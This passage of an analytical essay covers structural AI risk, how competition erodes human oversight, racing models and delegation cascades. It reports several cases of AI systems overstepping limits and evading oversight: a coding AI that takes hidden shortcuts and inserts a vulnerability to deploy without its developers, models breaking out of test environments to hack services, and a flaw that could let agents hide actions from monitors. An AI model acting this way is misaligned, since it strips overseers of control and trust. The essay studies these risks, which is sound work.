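*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a sharper criterion. It sorts the ways AI could severely harm humanity into misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

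Under this counterfactual test, a harm is structural if it would still have happened after changing any one of the parties. The Uber crash therefore isn't structural, since an engineer who left the brake on would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the same crash to illustrate structural causes, and Dafoe is also an author of the DeepMind paper. The two texts are compatible because the DeepMind test applies to one harm that happened, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with the level of risk. If one engineer had insisted on the brake, the pressure to impress the chief executive would have remained, and a different shortcut might have led to a different crash.

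Shah and colleagues give a second definition later in the paper. It defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract it. The first condition excludes misuse and misalignment, and the second excludes mistakes, which result from a short sequence of outputs. The definition doesn't mention the number of parties or what would happen if one of them changed. One example given is that AI companions may distract people from more genuine pursuits. This fits the second definition but appears not to fit the first definition, because someone can prevent the harm to themselves by no longer using a companion.

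The inconsistency matters little for the paper, which sets structural risks aside because a developer can rarely deal with them alone, and which warns that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. It matters a great deal for the critics' reply. A war that two AI systems start deliberately may be structural under the first definition, but it can't be under the second, however strongly their incentives pushed them into it. The first definition is the better test of the reply because it doesn't require structural risks to be slow.

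### Processes that keep their course

Critch's full term is "robust agent-agnostic process", and its two adjectives name separate properties. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates them with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the way and the people behind follow, but they can swap places without changing where the group ends up, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

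The post's main story, the Production Web, illustrates the second mark through variants that change who does what. In the first variant, companies buy software that advises their managers and soon replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. One of them develops software that can also do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm, and even their boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

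In the second variant, companies automate engineering first. They buy software that writes code, and one of them later develops software that can manage. The rest of the story is the same. Critch attributes both endings to competitive pressure to produce, which operates whichever profession the companies automate first.

The two variants explain the idea, but they are not evidence that real economies work this way, since Critch wrote both and chose their ending. Evidence would have to come from a model or a historical record in which the agents and the order of events vary while the outcome stays the same. Critch does offer a reason to expect this, which is that a robust process probably contains a control loop, meaning feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, the loop is competition, which eliminates slow producers, whoever they are.

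Critch's concept differs from the idea behind the avalanche comparison because it includes a control loop, although *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls the two essentially the same. Many different hikers could set off the same avalanche, so it has the second mark. But if one hiker turns back, nothing about the slope brings another to replace them. By contrast, when a company withdraws from a profitable market, a rival has reason to expand to serve its customers. Critch remarks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the loops that keep such processes going.

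An agent-agnostic process is also not necessarily harmful. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among ways of regulating AI, because it might keep protecting society whichever regulators took part. His term describes how a process behaves, so one has to judge separately whether its result is bad.

### How many, how fast and how structural

The critics' reply conflates three questions: how many agents take part, whether the harm is gradual, and whether it is structural. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies a sudden loss of control over AI as the work of a single agent and the result of a direct chain of causes. A gradual loss of control involves many agents and non-linear causes, meaning feedback loops and small failures that combine in unexpected ways. Chin notes that writers often call risks with non-linear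 causes structural. The three questions are easy to conflate because many agents, gradual harm and structural risk go together in these two scenarios, though they need not in others.

They do not always go together. Chin treats the number of agents and the type of causation as separate dimensions, and classifies geopolitical conflict over AI as non-linear while leaving the number of agents open. Many people can also contribute to a failure that has one source. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a monoculture, in which critical infrastructure everywhere relies on the same AI model. If a flaw in that model brings down hospitals and power grids together, thousands of organisations have contributed to enormous harm by choosing the same supplier. But fixing that one model would have prevented the harm, so this failure is not structural by the counterfactual test.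 The reliance on one supplier may still be structural, since no single hospital could have ended it by choosing differently.

Expert usage does not support a sharp contrast between "multi-agent" and "structural" risks either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, attributes multi-agent risks to incentives, to the structure of multi-agent systems, or to both. Incentives can lead to conflict or collusion, and the structure can produce cascading failures and selection pressures.

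Risks also differ in speed. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or unrecoverable decline. The decisive route, which most earlier writers had in mind, is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

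A scenario set in 2040 shows how the smaller disruptions might combine. Fabricated evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have given criminals a way into power grids, surveillance has worn down trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Some people in the scenario also use AI maliciously, for example to engineer pathogens, so an accumulative risk can consist partly of misuse. Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how the damage builds up, regardless of motive.

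The accumulative route also ends in a sudden collapse, so "gradual" can describe the cause of a harm, the harm itself, or both. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. A single large sell order set off the crash, and automated traders amplified it. The shift to automated high-speed trading had taken years.

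Some writers make slowness part of the definition. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines structural risks as those in which harm arises from an accumulation of events, so that nobody can blame a single actor or action, and gives the many side effects of oil as an example. This definition suits the critics, but it assumes that structural risks are slow, which Critch deliberately left open. He asked readers not to concentrate on speed and wrote a fast version of the Production Web with the same competitive pressure as the slow ones. In it, software organisations that trade in a digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin to cover the Earth with factories early in the second year.

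### Hard cases

Cases in which the three answers differ show what the definitions commit one to.

Suppose two superintelligences each threaten to destroy a disputed resource, and much else, unless the other gives way. If neither does, the result is like the crash in Chicken. It involves two agents and sudden harm, and it fails the counterfactual test because either system could have yielded. But an owner who knows that rivals exploit cautious systems has a reason not to build a cautious one, so from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective the crash still has a structural cause.

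Mutual cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, is structural by the counterfactual test, because the deal still fails if only one side stops cheating. This is so even though the harm involves only two agents and may be over in a single round. It lacks Critch's second mark, however, because with two players and no outsiders, nobody can take over the role of a player who leaves. Critch's concept is therefore narrower than DeepMind's in this respect.

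Critch's flash war is harder to classify. Two countries each build an AI system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a second version, people watch the detectors and make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate, so a false alarm has the same result. Critch concludes that the underlying process is one major threat deterring another, and suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call it a structural risk. He also accepts that the war is an accident in the ordinary sense, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely.

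This particular war is not structural by the counterfactual test, because repairing the faulty detector would have prevented it. But whether the risk of some such war is structural depends on the number of countries. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's detector has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a war by mistake. With two countries, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent, and perfecting one detector halves it. With ten countries, the risk is about 9.6 per cent, and perfecting one detector reduces it to about 8.6 per cent. Only the ten-country risk could fairly be called "basically unchanged". Removing the threats themselves is harder, because a country that gives up its own threat while its rival keeps one may invite attack.

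The reverse case is a single AI that slowly gains influence. Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes software and is rewarded when developers deploy its work. It learns to pursue deployment for its own sake and takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. As the developers grow confident, they give it more permissions and less oversight, until it can insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without them. This risk is gradual but not structural, because correcting one system's goals would have prevented it.

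| Case | Agents | Speed | Would changing one party have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two superintelligences refuse to yield | Two | Sudden | Yes, if either had yielded |
| Both sides cheat on a deal | Two | Can be immediate | No |
| Flash war | Two countries | Sudden, after a long build-up | Yes for this war, but a later false alarm could start another |
| AI coder gains permissions | One AI and its developers | Gradual | Yes |
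| Production Web | Many companies | Gradual in most versions | No, others would take its place |

### Which bargaining failures are structural

The counterfactual test does not limit which changes one may imagine, and this gap matters for research on war. Either side can avert almost any two-sided war by surrendering, so if surrender counts, hardly any such war is structural. It would be reasonable to count only changes that leave the party making them no worse off than the harm would. Yielding in Chicken would still count, because a driver is better off yielding than crashing.

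With this restriction, some of the failures that Clifton's agenda discusses are structural and some are not. When two countries fight because one overestimates its chance of winning, the failure is not structural, because that country could have prevented the war, to its own benefit, by correcting its estimate. The failure is structural when they fight because neither can trust the other to keep to the terms. A private decision by one country to be honest changes nothing, since the other can't see it, and trusting the rival anyway could be worse for it than fighting. The failure in the twenty-player letter game is also structural, because one participant's generosity doesn't change anyone else's incentive to be selfish.

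Therefore, the label "multi-agent but not structural" can't be true of the early research as a whole, and it is least true of the work that best fits the critics' description. FairBot and similar programs solved the problem of mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a structural failure by DeepMind's test. Shah and colleagues would probably agree, because they write that most harms from alignment failures between several people and several AI systems would be mainly structural by their definition.

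The critics can still say that the early models contained neither gradual change nor a supply of replacements for agents who drop out, which Critch's concept requires. This claim is narrower and more accurate than the claim that the models missed structural risk.

### Is the category too vague?

A sceptic could reply that the term "structural risk" is not worth keeping because too much depends on how it is defined. Its supporters use it very broadly. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, in the way that climate change is. He includes the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known proponent of the single-superintelligence picture, because developers in them race each other and cut corners. If Krueger is right, even the work that the critics accuse of ignoring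 structural risk was partly about it.

Others apply "structural" to a single organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the companies building AI may be "structurally predisposed" to drift towards failure even if no one is negligent or malicious and they complete every safety procedure. This structure consists of relations between colleagues and departments, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mostly about competitors. Under the counterfactual test, such a failure may be structural if one counts each employee as a separate party, but may not be if one counts the whole organisation as one.

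In a later comment below *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, its author wrote that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it comes mostly from incentives, but the author found it unclear what "mostly" would mean and thought the label added confusion.

In the discussion below Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

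These objections are strong against attempts to sort whole risks into categories, but weaker against the counterfactual test, which poses a definite question about a single harm. Two people who disagree about the flash war can trace their disagreement to the fact that one is considering this particular war and the other the chance of any such war. They couldn't trace a disagreement over the word "mostly" in the same way.

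Whether one party could prevent a harm by changing its behavior also affects what to do about it. If it could, a regulator can concentrate on that party. If not, several parties have to change together, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider especially difficult between countries because no higher authority can enforce an agreement. Another commenter on Krueger's post used guns as an example. Better safety procedures can prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, and better laws may prevent some school shootings, but reducing deaths in war takes better relations between countries.

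## Competitive erosion of oversight

Human oversight of AI takes time and money. A company that has people check its systems' work, or delays a release to run more tests, usually moves more slowly than a rival that does neither. Competitive erosion of oversight is the loss of human checks that follows when companies that keep them fall behind companies that don't. It can happen through choice, when companies drop their checks because they expect to benefit. It can also happen through selection, when careless companies outgrow careful ones even though no company changes its policy.

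### Choice and selection

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to keep human oversight. A firm that drops it gains 3 from lower costs and faster releases, but also adds to a danger that all ten share, which reduces every firm's payoff by 1, including its own. If *k* of the other nine firms drop oversight, a firm that keeps it gets −*k*, while a firm that drops it gets 3 − (*k* + 1), or 2 − *k*. Each firm therefore gets 2 more by dropping oversight, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten drop it, each gets 3 − 10 = −7, compared with 0 if all ten keep it.

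This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, and the harm is structural by the counterfactual test. Once all ten have dropped oversight, a firm that restores it falls from −7 to −9, and the other nine still lose 6 each. The example is mild because the firms bear all the danger they create. If the public bore it instead, each firm would gain 3 and have no selfish reason to want an agreement.

Selection can reduce oversight across an industry without any firm deciding to reduce its own. Suppose that firms with little oversight begin with 1 per cent of the market and careful firms with 99 per cent. Because the careless firms are a little cheaper and faster, the ratio of their share to the careful firms' share grows by 10 per cent each period. The careless firms then have about 10 per cent of the market after 25 periods, more than half after 49, and about 93 per cent after 75, even though every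 firm still follows the policy it started with.

The two mechanisms need different remedies. A fine of more than 2 for dropping oversight would change every decision in the ten-firm game. Persuading careful firms to stay careful would not stop selection, because they never planned to change. Stopping selection requires removing the careless firms' growth advantage, which would keep market shares where they are. Selection can also serve as the control loop in one of Critch's agent-agnostic processes.

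### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early game-theoretic model of the first mechanism. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by skimping on safety. A journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

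A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and one of them can overtake the rest by cutting a few precautions.

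Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. Under the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of safety, *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it runs an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). Above that level, each team gains by cutting safety, and below it, each gains by raising it.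 If μ is at least *en*, all the teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) or 1, whichever is lower. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have to catch up. But the most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even that team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, the best team again wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and its AI would then succeed less than 30 per cent of the time. If the second team stays behind, its expected payoff is half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake.

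The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut precautions.

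Public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low, although the paper's abstract states that danger increases the more the teams know. With two teams, and μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because every team is less likely to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

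This model counts against the critics' reply because it represents one of the failures they say such models cannot represent. It works with any number of players and doesn't require them to read each other's code. Unlike FairBot, a racing team can learn only how strong its rivals are, which doesn't help it hold anyone to an agreement.

The danger also counts as structural under the counterfactual test. With five teams, full enmity, no information and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If one team switched to complete safety, it would win fewer than one race in 10,000, so the chance of disaster would hardly change.

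The model belongs at least partly to the early research. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the 2013 version, but Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI.

Critics can still object that the model leaves out gradual change. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach equilibrium, but they calculate only the end point. The race happens once, with the same teams throughout, and a single powerful AI decides the outcome. The model therefore covers how teams choose their precautions but leaves out selection, in which the mix of firms changes over time.

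### The safety that competition threatens

Competition often makes products safer because customers will pay for safety, which is why car makers and sellers of baby equipment advertise their safety records. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective on AI risk, has answered the objection that AI companies will do likewise by arguing that competition threatens only the kinds of safety that do not help a company win. If customers abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files, its maker will fix the problem without outside pressure, but it has less reason to pay for checks that protect people who will never be its customers.

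*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team's own precautions benefit it if it wins but never help it win. The model therefore does not cover oversight that also improves a product, and a reader who applies it to all safety work will overestimate how much competition erodes oversight.

Dafoe measures the pressure by how much extra effort raises a company's chance of winning. Extra effort makes little difference if luck decides the contest, or if one company is far ahead or far behind, so the pressure is greatest when rivals are level. This matches the race with public information, where the leader's safety shrinks along with its lead. In Dafoe's view, companies in a close contest may accept more danger to themselves, because each has to keep up with what the others are willing to risk. Harm to outsiders makes the problem much worse, but it can exist without such harm.

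### Cooperation between firms that keep meeting

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could slowly weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, mostly raises objections about wealth, culture and misaligned AI, but it also asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. It argues that so few people are easier to coordinate, that governments can regulate companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn everyone about what was coming. It says these people are probably in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, "which allows a stable cooperative solution".

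The arithmetic of the ten-firm game supports this objection. Suppose the firms play the game every period, and each values a payoff in the next period at *d* times the same payoff now. All ten keep oversight until one drops it, and then all ten drop it permanently. The first firm to drop it gains 2 at once and loses 7 in every later period. Those losses are worth 7*d*/(1 − *d*) to it now, which is at least 2 when *d* is 2/9 or more, so the firm then gains nothing overall by dropping oversight. The threshold in the earlier two-player example was higher, at one half, so the ten firms can cooperate even if they care rather little about the future.

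The threshold is low because the collapse does so much damage. With *n* firms it is 2/(*n* − 1), or one half for five firms and two thirds for four. Fewer firms need more patience to cooperate in this game, because a collapse involving fewer firms does less damage and so deters less. A small group may find it easier to watch its members, but small numbers alone don't guarantee cooperation.

The firms may not reach the cooperative equilibrium even though it exists. If every firm expects the others to drop oversight in every period, each does best to drop it too. The threat may also fail to deter a violation, because after one occurs, all ten firms would do better to forgive it than to lose 7 in every future period, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat.

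The calculation also assumes that everyone sees a violation at once. But oversight happens inside a company, and outsiders may not notice when reviewers start to approve work without reading it. Let *q* be the chance in each period that the other firms discover a violation. A cheating firm now gains 2 in every period until they do, and the threat deters it only if *d* is at least 2/(2 + 7*q*). The threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.36 if *q* is one half, and to 0.74 if *q* is one tenth. Poor monitoring can also cause false alarms. If the firms wrongly conclude once every 50 periods that one of them has cheated, their agreement will collapse after 50 periods on average, even though nobody broke it.

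New firms are another difficulty because some may not care about the threat. Their founders might plan to sell within a year, or have no chance against established rivals unless they move faster. Suppose that in each period, with probability *x*, such a firm arrives and the agreement collapses whatever the original ten do. An agreement that may soon end anyway is worth less to the ten, and the threshold becomes 2/9 divided by 1 − *x*. If *x* is one fifth, the threshold rises only to 0.28. But if violations are also hard to detect, with *q* at one tenth, the same *x* gives a threshold of 0.93. With detection that poor, the threat can't sustain cooperation once *x* exceeds about 26 per cent, however much the firms value the future.

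Threats have no effect on selection. They work on a firm that is deciding whether to drop oversight, but no firm makes that decision in the market-share example. An agreement would have to bind the careless firms that are already growing, and those firms would have to give up their advantage to join.

The same notes include an attempt at the best case against their own objection. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. The people in charge are numerous and divided, and many deny that anything is going wrong. Two countries also have trouble verifying each other's AI systems. To find out whether the other country's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would need to inspect its code and training data. Each country refuses to allow this until the inspecting AI has itself been inspected, because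 that AI might pass on secrets, so neither inspection can start.

These countries lack the transparency that lets two FairBots cooperate, and each has a good reason not to provide it. The notes describe the scenario as more convincing than expected, but still predict that fewer actors would hold power, which would make coordination easier.

One reply, from a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, added a problem about patience. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders make that choice, others have to compete on the same terms, since they need power in the short run to have any influence later. In the repeated game, this amounts to a few players with a low *d* breaking an agreement that everyone else would have kept. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends less on the number of players than on how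 impatient the least patient ones are and whether the others can exclude them.

### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI to win customers, voters and readers makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements based on politicians' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

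El and Zou compared two training methods. One trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each message. They then gave the trained models 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

These results are for the method that includes the audience's thoughts. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

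| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as silicone, a detail the product description did not mention. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements, and slightly more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts.

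The figures in the abstract sound more dramatic, but some of them combine results that should be kept separate. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the election figures mix results from different models. Deception was also rare to begin with, so the 14 per cent rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

Two of the results also fit badly with the idea that models become more successful by becoming less honest. Llama's posts became more popular and were less often false. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but its pitches won barely more often than before.

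El and Zou checked one result with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that people preferred the dishonest ones.

The experiment doesn't test the ten-firm game, because it has no rival firms and nobody in it decides to give up oversight. It is closer to selection, with the audience choosing among messages as customers choose among firms. A company that trained its models this way could end up with less honest models even if none of its managers wanted that. Competitive erosion depends on whether a company that filtered out the false messages would lose customers, which El and Zou did not test.

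### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The race model with public information predicts this, because a leader in that model can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

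Later events fit less well. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

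Anthropic also slowed some of its work in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but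 they had not verified this by late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. As of 3 December the delay was still in force. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

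OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence against the ten-firm game. Companies would not stop their own training if they always gained by dropping precautions, as they do in a single round of the game, but both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its own systems. A company has selfish reasons to prevent such incidents, so much of the work done during the pauses may fall outside the part of safety that Dafoe says competition threatens.

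Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He also called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft, which is in Anthropic's own interest. But Amodei also wanted time to improve the model's alignment, which also benefits people outside the company.

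The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than a race model would suggest. Its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. But this is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because on the same day a broker rated the shares favourably and they joined a major stock index.

More complex models can account for all of this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities choose complete safety when skill matters enough or enmity is low enough. In the repeated game, a firm can hold back because it expects others to do the same. A temporary delay also sets a firm back much less than giving up speed for good, and Anthropic can end its delay whenever a rival gets too close. The February policy change, in which Anthropic gave up a rule that could have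 forced it to stop, is therefore compatible with the later November delay, in which it chose to stop part of its work.

The pauses also do little to prevent selection against careful companies. If careful companies stop for a few weeks and careless ones don't, the careless ones gain ground each time, whatever the careful companies intended. OpenAI's researchers similarly wanted common safety rules because cautious companies would otherwise lose to competitors that ignore the risks. Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply.

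## Delegation cascades

Companies may hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, but people also delegate to save time or get better results. A principal is a person or organisation that gives a task to someone else, and the agent is whoever takes it on. A delegation cascade is a chain of these hand-overs. Each one seems reasonable to whoever makes it, but by the end the first principal no longer steers the result.

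Suppose the head of a hospital asks an AI system to plan next year's budget so that the poorest patients wait less for treatment. The system gives the staffing plan to a second system, which gives the night rota to a third, and so on. Each system passes on a task that the next can do faster, and slightly changes the task's description. The head signs the finished budget, which balances but does little for the poorest patients.

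A cascade differs from a single bad delegation, where one hand-over is at fault and the principal can fix it by choosing another agent or giving clearer instructions. It also differs from a deliberate seizure of control because it can happen without anyone wanting control. The AI coder that Shah and colleagues describe, which takes shortcuts to get its work deployed until it can do without its developers, is an example of such a seizure.

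### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when an agent's motives differ from its principal's. The agent may withhold information or put its own aims first. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although some models have concealed their aims in controlled tests. A designer can still create the same problem by giving a system a flawed or incomplete objective. Tomašev et al. expect more difficulty once AI agents work for many people and for one another.

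In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and both the principal and an agent try to learn what each project would bring them. If the principal succeeds, they pick the best one. Otherwise, they do better to accept the agent's proposal than to choose blindly, provided that the two parties' interests overlap enough.

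Suppose the agent always knows the facts and the principal learns them in 60 per cent of cases. The agent then effectively decides the other 40 per cent. If a heavier workload means the principal learns the facts in only 10 per cent of cases, the agent decides 90 per cent, although nobody has changed the rules. The principal may even prefer this, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, as Aghion and Tirole showed.

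Similarly, the head of the hospital has the right to reject any budget but no way to tell which ones to reject.

Delegation can also make sense for a worker and still harm the worker's institution. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In one setting, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. If the effort of doing the task lowers the worker's payoff by 4, the worker averages 0.5 by working alone and 3.1 by delegating without checking. The institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and loses 1.2 from the worker's effort (30 per cent of the worker's own loss), so unchecked delegation lowers its average payoff from 6.3 to 4.9.

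A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors will delegate without checking. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill can determine which. However, the main model covers only one worker and one task, so it cannot represent one delegation affecting the next.

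### Twenty hand-overs

If each hand-over preserves 98 per cent of the first principal's intent, 20 hand-overs preserve about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰), and 35 preserve less than half. The 98 per cent can mean either that every hand-over loses a little of the intent or that each has a 2 per cent chance of losing all of it.

The calculation assumes that the hand-overs are independent, so that a loss at one does not affect the chance of a loss at another. This assumption might fail for copies of the same AI model, because if one copy interprets an instruction correctly, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all twenty hand-overs succeed or fail together, and the chance that the intent survives is 98 per cent.

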